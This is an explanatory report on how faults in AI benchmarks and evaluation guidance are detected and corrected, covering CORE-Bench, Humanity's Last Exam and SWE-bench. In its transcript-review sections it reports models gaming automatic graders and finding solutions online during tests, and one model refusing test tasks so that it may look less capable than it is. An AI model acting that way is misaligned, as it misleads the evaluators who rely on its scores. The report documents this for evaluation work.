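# How Errors in AI Safety Standards and Evaluation Catalogs Are Corrected

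## What counts as an error in evaluation guidance, and what does correcting it involve?

Evaluation guidance is any published instruction on how to test an AI system, whether a standard, a best-practice document, a benchmark or a catalog entry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A catalog is a public, searchable collection of evaluation tools or benchmarks, usually made by people other than the catalog's publisher. Companies use this guidance when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and governments have started to refer to it in law. Some of it is wrong, and the methods for correcting it come mostly from engineering standards, scientific journals and software.

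CORE-Bench, a typical case, tests whether an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools over many steps) can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In late November 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent evaluation project at Princeton, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the scoring program rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The leaderboard team checked and agreed. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on December 3, 2025, it accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth.

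Most of the score's rise from 42% to 95% came from a change unrelated to grading. Carlini had also replaced the leaderboard's scaffold, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its commands, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which alone raised the score to 78%. The corrections account for the remaining 17 points.

By then Inspect Evals, an open-source catalog, offered its own version of CORE-Bench. Its *CORE-Bench* changelog lists a rounding fix under December 23, almost three weeks after the leaderboard team's post. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites the benchmark as evidence of how fast AI is improving, with scores rising from about 20% in 2024 to saturation (close to 100%) fifteen months later. Those two scores come from different scaffolds and different grading. The conclusion that AI improved quickly still holds, because if the nine tasks were the only faulty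 ones among the 45 in the test set, they could have lowered the 2024 agents' scores by at most 20 points.

### Who publishes evaluation guidance

Standards organizations have the most formal authority. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue several types of document, and their joint rulebook sets the approval and content rules for each (ISO/IEC, 2026). An International Standard needs a two-thirds majority among the national members that participate in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A Technical Specification, which covers a subject still under development, also needs a two-thirds majority and may also contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.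 A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or recommendations. A mistaken formula therefore matters more in an International Standard, which a contract or regulator may oblige a company to follow, than in a Technical Report.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and publishes testing methods. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Their publications vary. In June 2026 alone, AISI released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, parts of its evaluation software, and a joint statement with Germany. Developers don't have to follow any of this material, but it is published in a government's name.

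Independent evaluators have no such backing. They include the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The influence of the scores, leaderboards and methods they publish depends on how much readers trust them.

Catalogs are influential because they are convenient. AISI launched Inspect Evals with two partners, and Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described it as a repository of community contributions, with dozens of evaluations ready to run. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it. In a funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, one of the founding partners, listed AISI, METR, the think tank RAND and CAISI among the repository's users. Arcadia had a reason to present an impressive list, but if the list is even roughly right, a bug in a volunteer's code can end up in a government's safety test.

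A test can also gain legal force from a law that relies on it, whoever wrote the test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review from the European Commission's research service, lists the places where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks. These include the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and the classification of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A benchmark that a few academics wrote for a conference could therefore affect which legal duties a company has.

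### Five kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key or a scoring bug. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked six physics benchmarks. One question, from a benchmark called PHYBench, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$ with a fourth ball on top. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the answer key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the scoring program gave it zero. The physicists audited only questions where the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. On the three benchmarks that draw on public material, they blamed the grader or the benchmark for 148 of the 152 cases they audited, and the model for four. Because of how the cases were selected, these figures don't give an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole, but they do suggest that the last "unsolved" questions on a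 benchmark deserve a lot of suspicion.

Statistical mistakes are harder to see, and one of them lay behind the trouble at CORE-Bench. The benchmark's creators knew that a paper's code may give slightly different results each time. They ran each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. With mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ over three runs, the usual formula is

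$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \;\approx\; \bar{x} \pm 5.0\,s.$$

This is reasonable as long as the runs differ. When the code is deterministic, all three runs give the same result, so $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An answer the agent rounded to two decimals then falls outside the interval.

Another statistical mistake is to read too much into small differences between scores. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, one entry scores 44.4% and the next four score 42.2%, a difference of one task out of 45. Nearly every entry is based on a single run, and the standard error for a score in that range is about 7 percentage points.

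A test with a perfect answer key can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people make with it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

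Bean and colleagues also tried to find out how common such weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 and a screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then went through those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. Among the results:

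- 78.2% of the papers defined the thing they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% of the papers presented evidence for construct validity.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures describe what the papers report. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, so the figures don't show that 46.6% of benchmarks are invalid. The coding was also somewhat noisy. On the 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness, and that finding probably doesn't depend on a few disputed codings.

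Sometimes a test is sound but the advice to use it is wrong. The Needle-in-a-Haystack test hides one fact in a long text and checks whether a model can find it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is a poor test of systems that look up documents before they answer, because those systems usually have to find several pieces of information and reason over them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in data where the label marks the better of two responses. Nearly tied pairs may be usable for training a model, since the noise averages out over many examples, but they make bad test questions because benchmark scoring assumes every label is correct. In cases like these, the correction belongs in the guidance, and the people who built the test or dataset may have nothing to fix.

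Guidance can also start out right and go out of date. The task that the leaderboard team removed from CORE-Bench required a dataset from a web address that no longer works. Models can also improve until a test no longer distinguishes between them, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is a less visible way for a benchmark to age. It occurs when a model is exposed in training to the benchmark's tasks or answers, which can raise its score without raising its ability. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is a likely example, because models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, because public test questions end up in the web text that models learn from.

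### What the correction terms mean

Because CORE-Bench had several of these faults at once, no single term covers what happened to it.

| Term | Meaning | On CORE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erratum or corrigendum | A published notice that corrects specific errors in a document that otherwise stays in force | Fits the eight regraded tasks |
| Retraction | A public statement that people should no longer rely on a result or recommendation, with the original kept on record | Too strong: most of the grading was sound |
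| Withdrawal | The formal ending of a standard's or document's valid status by the body that issued it | Doesn't apply: the benchmark never had a formal status |
| Deprecation | Advice to stop using a benchmark or tool, in whole (full) or for certain parts or versions (partial) | Partial, for the task with the dead link |
| Supersession | Replacement of a sound older version or result by a newer one, without a finding that the old one was invalid | Fits the step from 42% to 78%, which came from a new scaffold |
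| Semantic versioning | Three-part version numbers (such as 2.1.3) that show whether a change is a redesign, an addition or a bug fix | The catalog's 2.0.0, which contains the rounding fix |

Withdrawal implies much less fault than retraction. The publisher MDPI, in *Amending the Scientific Record*, quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which reserves retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings. A Publicly Available Specification goes out of force at the end of its six years even if it contains no errors. Corrections can also be withdrawn. ISO/IEC (2014) issued a corrigendum to the information-security standard 27001 in September 2014 and withdrew it in October 2022, the month a new edition of the standard came out.

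San Joaquin and colleagues use "partial deprecation" to mean updating a benchmark, keeping the sound parts and fixing the bad ones. In the table, it means only advising people to stop using the bad parts, since a maintainer can give that advice without ever producing a fix.

A version number does not always show why a score changed. By the usual convention, a bug fix like the rounding fix should change only the last of the three numbers. The Inspect Evals maintainers instead raised the version from 1.0.1 to 2.0.0, presumably because scores from the two versions are not comparable. The same release also gave the agent internet access and changed how it handles images, so a user whose score changed cannot tell from the version number which change was responsible.

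### From detection to repair

Any correction involves five steps: detect the fault, confirm it, decide what to do, notify people, and repair whatever depended on the error. With CORE-Bench, Carlini detected the problem and the leaderboard team confirmed it within three days. The decision was easy because the same team had built the benchmark and ran the leaderboard. To amend a standard, by contrast, an ISO committee has to open a new project and put the text to a vote. Some benchmarks have nobody left to decide because their developers have moved on. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that government agencies or industry panels step in for such benchmarks.

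To notify people, the team published its post and put a note above the leaderboard. San Joaquin and colleagues would add direct messages to key users whose results may no longer hold. Journals have worked on this for longer. COPE's revised guidelines call for retraction notices that anyone can read for free, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

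The publisher cannot finish a repair alone and often does not know who relied on the guidance. Anyone can install the catalog's code, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), with a single command and without signing up, so the maintainers have no complete list of users to notify. People also copy the material. ISO and IEC members have the right to republish a standard as their own national one. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks, and Land and Bikel traced mistakes in GSM8K into later benchmarks, where they sometimes appear in many generated variants of the same question. Fixing GSM8K does not correct those copies unless someone changes them too.

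On the CORE-Bench team's own leaderboard, only the top entry of 49 shows a corrected score. The team notes that many grading errors appear only with capable agents, so the errors may have had little effect on the weaker entries, but they could plausibly have lowered the second-placed agent's score of 62% by a few points.

The difficulty of a repair depends on where the fault was. If it was in the scoring, anyone who kept the transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did during the test) can regrade the old answers without running the model again. This is feasible for the leaderboard, which offers its run records for download. If the fault was in the test environment, as with the missing internet access in the catalog's version, someone has to repeat the whole run. On CORE-Bench, a run cost $87 for the top entry and $510 for one of the Opus 4.1 entries. Once a developer takes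 a model offline, repeating the run is no longer possible.

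## How are errors in evaluations found?

A user found the errors in CORE-Bench by looking at answers that the scoring program had rejected. Experts find other errors by re-marking a benchmark's answers, and evaluators find some by reading the transcripts of their own tests or having AI models read them. This work takes time and money, so people usually check only part of a benchmark, and which part they choose affects what they find.

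### Re-marking the answers

The most direct method is to have experts work through the questions and compare their answers with the answer key. The best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, which AI companies cited for years as a headline score. In 2024, a project called MMLU-Redux rechecked part of it. San Joaquin and colleagues report that the project estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and that it found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

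A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score around 93.5%, or slightly more if some of the flawed questions still have a usable key. Contamination is one plausible explanation for a score well above that.

Re-marking a whole benchmark is expensive, so auditors often take a random sample. Suppose they check 100 questions and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest error rate that the audit still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

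$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

An audit that finds no errors in 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or around 75 wrong answers in a benchmark of 2,500 questions. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is $3/n$ for a clean sample of size $n$, so auditors need about 300 clean questions to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

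This calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error in their sample. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6%. The limit also applies only to the benchmark as a whole. A random 100 questions from MMLU would probably include just one or two on virology, so an audit of that size could easily miss that most of the virology questions are flawed.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

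In 2025 two groups published very different error rates for the same benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 public questions, which were meant to be too hard for current models.

The selection process for questions in Humanity's Last Exam made errors likely. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed (for multiple-choice questions, one model could succeed), as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then selected from these, and mainly judged whether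 a question fit the guidelines. They did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, according to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier version of the paper.

A question with a wrong answer key passes the first filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. A fairly careful group of contributors could therefore still produce a benchmark with many errors.

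FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The HLE team had done its own audits before release. It recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The team used the first round to find common types of bad question, removed or revised similar ones, and then audited a new sample. The final "expert disagreement rate" was 15.4%. The 2026 paper gives the sample size as 200 per round and the earlier version gives 300,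 so the margin of error is plus or minus 4 or 5 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

| Questions | What counts as an error | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All subjects (HLE team) | Organisers, author and auditors agree after discussion | 15.4% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (HLE team) | Several reviewers, with a chance for the author to reply | about 18% |
| The same subset (HLE team) | One dissenting expert is enough | 25% |
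| Chemistry and biology (FutureHouse, via The Decoder) | The answer is wrong or misleading, judging by published research | about 29% |

Most of the gap arises because the two sides count different things. Narrowing from all subjects to biology, chemistry and health adds about 3 points, and letting a single expert decide adds another 7. Sampling error could plausibly account for the remaining 4.

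FutureHouse and the HLE team disagree about what makes an answer correct. The HLE team argues that several reviewers are necessary because one of them may know of a decades-old paper that the others missed. That seems right, and it suggests that FutureHouse's figure is somewhat too high. The team also says that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot easily check in the literature. This defence is weaker, because the team promises in the same paper that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm doesn't meet that standard. Question authors also had money and co-authorship at stake, which may have made some of them reluctant to concede. Even the team's own figure implies that nearly 400 of the 2,500 questions are in dispute.

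In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified*, a two-stage check of the whole benchmark. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also made eight attempts at the question, and the group compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then decided whether to accept the question unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for flawed questions, and the internal experts chose or combined them.

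The group left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. It counted formatting problems and unnecessary steps in a worked solution as defects, and it marked questions as uncertain when it lacked the expertise to judge them. The 73% of HLE questions that were revised or marked uncertain are therefore not necessarily all wrong.

The test scores give a better idea of how many questions had serious faults. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up between 18% and 33% of the set. This estimate is rough because some of the gain may come from leaving out the uncertain questions.

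Another problem is that AI models helped with the verification. If experts lean towards an answer that several models agree on, models will score higher on the revised key whether or not that answer is right. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or key, and they treat this as evidence that their revisions work. The same objection applies to that evidence, although the experts had the final say, which should limit the effect.

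### Reading transcripts

Re-marking works when the fault is in the question or the answer key. In tests of AI agents, the fault is often in what happened during the run, which can't be seen from the score alone. The model may have refused the task, a tool may have broken, or the model may have reached the right result in a way the designers meant to rule out.

UK AISI looked for such problems in 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, in a study that its *Science of Evaluations* page dates to October 10, 2025. It ran nine models, which it kept anonymous, on 71 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The researchers first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks. They then used simple programs to record the length of every transcript, the kinds of message it contained and the tools the model called. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had a language model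 label the messages in a subset of transcripts.

The transcript lengths revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were refusals. B4 had been entering its refusals into the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could do those tasks. This error is dangerous in a safety test because the model may be more capable than it looks.

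Reading all 6,390 transcripts by hand would have been impractical. Many ran to more than 10,000 words, and if that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 4,000 hours. Using a model to check 90 failed attempts for one feature cost about £30, so checking every transcript for that feature would cost around £2,000 at the same rate.

UK AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. The researchers had no fixed protocol for what to note while reading, and the labelling model saw one message at a time, without the tested model's tool calls or hidden reasoning. The study also couldn't show how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it hadn't refused.

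CAISI looked for the opposite error, successes that a model didn't deserve. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, say that a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. They distinguish two types. In solution contamination, the model finds the solution during the test, for example online. (This is separate from contamination in training.) In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task. CAISI searched its old logs for both:

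| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (cybersecurity) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These numbers are lower bounds because human reviewers confirmed every success in the table, but the search may have missed others. CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

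The cases behind these averages were concentrated in one model or a few tasks. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks. They raised its score by about one percentage point at most, which would matter only in a very close comparison. The internal version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks in this analysis, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. The 4.8% figure therefore mostly reflects those tasks and could be much higher or lower on another set.

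Occasional spot checks don't help much when successful cheats are rare. If 0.3% of transcripts contain one, someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has a 74% chance of seeing none.

### Review by AI models

CAISI found these cases with AI reviewers. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewer model received the transcript, the score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known types of cheating with examples, plus an "other" category for anything unexpected. The reviewer rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. The system reported cases where three reviewers' ratings averaged at least 5.

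Getting this to work took several rounds. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can weed out false alarms later but will never see a case that nobody flagged. CAISI then refined its instructions, using the cases where reviewers disagreed with each other. Several changes made the reviewers more reliable:

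- telling them whether the model had passed the task, which they had trouble working out from the transcript
- giving them the intended solution
- showing them examples of what to flag and what to ignore
- stating the rules of the task more clearly in the first place

There is good evidence that AI reviewers find errors that people had missed, but much less evidence on how many errors the AI reviewers miss. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI reports what share of real problems its reviewers caught, or how often they raised false alarms. UK AISI checked some of its labels by hand and says that a statistical validation would have been better.

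A made-up example shows why an automated reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate both matter. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain a successful cheat, and that the reviewer catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 27 real cases and about 100 false ones. Nearly four in five flags are false, but the tool is still very useful because a person has to read only about 127 transcripts instead of 10,000. Without the human check, the reported cheating rate would be about four times the true rate.

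The three missed cases are harder to deal with. Even if a random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts contained no missed cases, the error rate could still be 3%, or almost 300 missed cases. It's more practical to plant known cases and count how many the reviewer finds, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces a joint paper on building and validating such tools, which CAISI and UK AISI have since worked on with other evaluators.

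AI models can also check answer keys, as they did for Zhai and colleagues. If a model repeatedly gives the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should probably review the question. This method misses mistakes that the models share with the person who wrote the key, because their wrong answers match. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Reports from users and paid bounties

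Users find errors that the publisher never thought to look for, and this takes no work from the publisher until someone has to check the reports. After HLE's release, its organisers started a bug bounty, which offers outsiders a reward for reporting errors. According to the HLE team, the organisers checked every report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate.

The bounty evidently left many errors in place, since Zhai and colleagues found plenty about a year after the release. This isn't surprising, because a question in an obscure field may have only a handful of potential critics, and most of them will never read it. The number of reports also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many questions users checked. If they report 50 errors, they may have looked at 100 questions or at all 2,500.

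The ERROR programme at the University of Bern, which applies the idea to published science, avoids part of this problem. It pays reviewers a fee to check a paper and adds a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. Because reviewers get the fee even if they find nothing, they still report back, so the programme can count the papers that passed as well as those that failed. However, a paper is checked only if its authors agree, and those who agree may be more careful than average.

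User reports of errors depend on access to evaluation logs and transcripts. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts logs for the systems it lists. CAISI notes that when users discovered that the test environment could expose later versions of the code, others could check which results this had affected. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while the models CAISI tested had it.

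Outsiders can't check UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks or the private part of CAISI's CVE-Bench for errors. Keeping these tests private protects them from contamination, but the institutes then have to find nearly all the errors themselves. As a compromise, CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

### Failures get more scrutiny than successes

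Many of these checks began with a failure. UK AISI's researchers started by reading failed attempts, Ansari and colleagues audited only rejected answers, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on problems its models kept failing. The user who checked CORE-Bench worked for the company whose model had scored low.

It makes sense to look for errors among the questions a model fails. As models improve, they answer most of the sound questions correctly, so faulty questions make up a growing share of their failures. Reviewing failures then turns up more errors per hour than reviewing successes. For a safety institute, a wrongly failed task is also more worrying than a wrongly passed one if it makes a dangerous model look harmless.

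Correcting the errors that reviewers find can make a score less accurate if they checked only some of the results. Suppose a model really solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails five good answers and wrongly passes five bad ones. The score is still 60, which is correct. A reviewer who checks only the failures will find and fix five errors and report 65, which is too high even though each correction is valid.

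How often this happens is unclear, because the audits above covered only what people chose to check, and none compared equal samples of passes and failures. CAISI, however, looked for undeserved successes, and so did the HLE team, which wanted its benchmark to stay hard. The team rechecked questions that models could answer with a search tool but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This suggests that whether people check passes or failures depends a lot on which result they would find unwelcome.

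UK AISI advises researchers to take an adversarial attitude to their own results. An easy way to do that is to have someone regrade random samples of both the passes and the failures without seeing the original marks. In the example above, a reviewer who did this would expect to find wrong passes as well as wrong failures, and would have no reason to raise the score to 65.

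## When is a benchmark repaired, and when is it retired?

When an audit finds errors in a benchmark, its owner can fix the faulty tasks, drop them, or tell people to stop using the whole benchmark. No agreed error rate determines which of these is right. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI and Scale AI found similar faults in one of these benchmarks. OpenAI stopped recommending it, while Scale AI repaired it.

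### Criteria and steps for deprecation

San Joaquin and colleagues give seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark, and expect others to add more:

- saturation, when scores are close to the ceiling
- contamination
- statistical bias, as in a test for anomalies where almost every sample is normal, so that a model can score well by always answering "normal"
- a high rate of annotation errors, such as wrong answers in the key
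- task obsolescence, for example when a test of reasoning still includes unscrambling letters into words
- invalidated assumptions, as with the Needle-in-a-Haystack test
- semantic drift, when the words or labels in a task change their meaning over time

The criteria for repairing or retiring a benchmark set no thresholds, and have been compared to case law, where precedents build up over time. A fixed limit would probably be arbitrary, because an error rate of 5% hardly matters while the best models score 40% but matters a lot once they score 94%. The drawback is that two careful people can apply the criteria to the same benchmark and reach different decisions.

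Whether to deprecate a benchmark in part or in full depends mostly on whether part of it is still sound. If some questions have leaked into training data, the developers can remove them and keep the rest. If the task has become irrelevant, editing questions won't help. Annotation errors can lead to partial or full deprecation, depending on how many there are and whether someone can correct them.

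San Joaquin and colleagues divide benchmark deprecation into assessment, reporting and notification. During assessment, the developers or an outside body track scores, read criticism of the benchmark and consult its users. If an outside body makes the decision, it should offer an appeals process with a contact person and a timeline. The developers can use the appeal to propose a partial deprecation instead. The report then gives the reasons, the evidence, a timeline and an alternative benchmark, and explains how to interpret old results. The deprecation notice should appear where people found the benchmark, and catalogs should mark the entry visibly.

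Much of this builds on earlier work about datasets. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, proposed a standard procedure and a central repository to track changes and deprecations. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises what a deprecation notice covers, which is the reasons, the plan for removal, ways to limit the harm, appeals, a timeline, and who may still have access afterwards. The framework also asks researchers to confirm in future papers that they aren't using a deprecated version. San Joaquin and colleagues add the criteria specific to benchmarks and the option of partial deprecation. They also point out that benchmarks should be easier to replace than training data, because a developer can run a new test on an existing model without retraining it.

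Checklists for benchmark quality have included less about retirement. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. Three concern maintenance: whether someone has checked within the last year that the code works, whether users have a channel for feedback, and whether the developers list a contact person. No criterion concerns retirement, because the group reasoned that it couldn't assess the retirement of benchmarks that were still active. But it could have checked whether the developers had a retirement plan, which San Joaquin and colleagues recommend writing when the benchmark is created. As good practice, Reuel and colleagues recommend announcing the plan, archiving the data and code, and marking the benchmark as "retired" wherever people find it. They list saturation, loss of relevance and better alternatives as reasons for retiring a benchmark,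 but not errors.

### The first repair of SWE-bench

San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a partly fictional deprecation report for the original SWE-bench as an example. In it, they tell users to switch to SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version. Within a year of their paper, OpenAI was advising people to stop using Verified as well.

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each problem starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. Hidden tests check the result. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

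The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the project pylint, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name will fail. In an example from the mathematics library sympy, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs. The tests check all three, but the problem description covers only one.

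In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three working independently on each. It released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, together with the reviewers' notes on every problem. According to figures that San Joaquin and colleagues quote, the reviewers' findings led OpenAI to filter out 68.3% of the problems, so this was really a partial deprecation. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, however, OpenAI says that the new set "supersedes" the original, which suggests that the original was sound. OpenAI also left the surviving problems unchanged, so any faults in them that the reviewers missed carried over to the new version.

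### Why OpenAI gave up on Verified

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

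The audit, published on February 23, 2026, concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the pylint example.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, as in the sympy example.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 hard problems in the audit. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. For the whole benchmark, 16.4% is a lower bound, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Since o3 consistently passed those, their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones.

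Even 82 faulty problems are enough to make a comparison between the best models unreliable. A model that solved all 418 other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

OpenAI's other objection was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which concerned the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three other models for memorized content, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems.

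GPT-5 could see the answers during this exercise and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaked answers. The evidence that contamination exists is therefore fairly good, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems are affected or how much contamination raised any model's score. This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability.

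Still, retiring Verified as a test for the best models was reasonable. Rewriting 82 sets of tests was possible, but it would not have undone models' exposure to solutions that had been public for years. The benchmark may still be somewhat useful for weaker models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, still covers it on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, using the 484 problems that work on its systems, but with the label "Flawed".

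OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its contamination check on Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI did not mention any review of Pro's tests in the announcement, even though faulty tests were one of its two reasons for dropping Verified.

### Early warnings about Pro

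SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks from 11 software projects. Like the original SWE-bench, it takes its tests from real fixes, but people have added written requirements to each task to make up for vague issue descriptions.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside auditor who had reviewed 100 random Pro tasks with Claude's help warned that Pro was much worse than Verified. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one task asks for a way to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task has the opposite problem. Its tests fail a correct solution because Pro copied them from a point in the project's history when the developers had made an "is not one of" check do the same thing as "is one of", which they later fixed.

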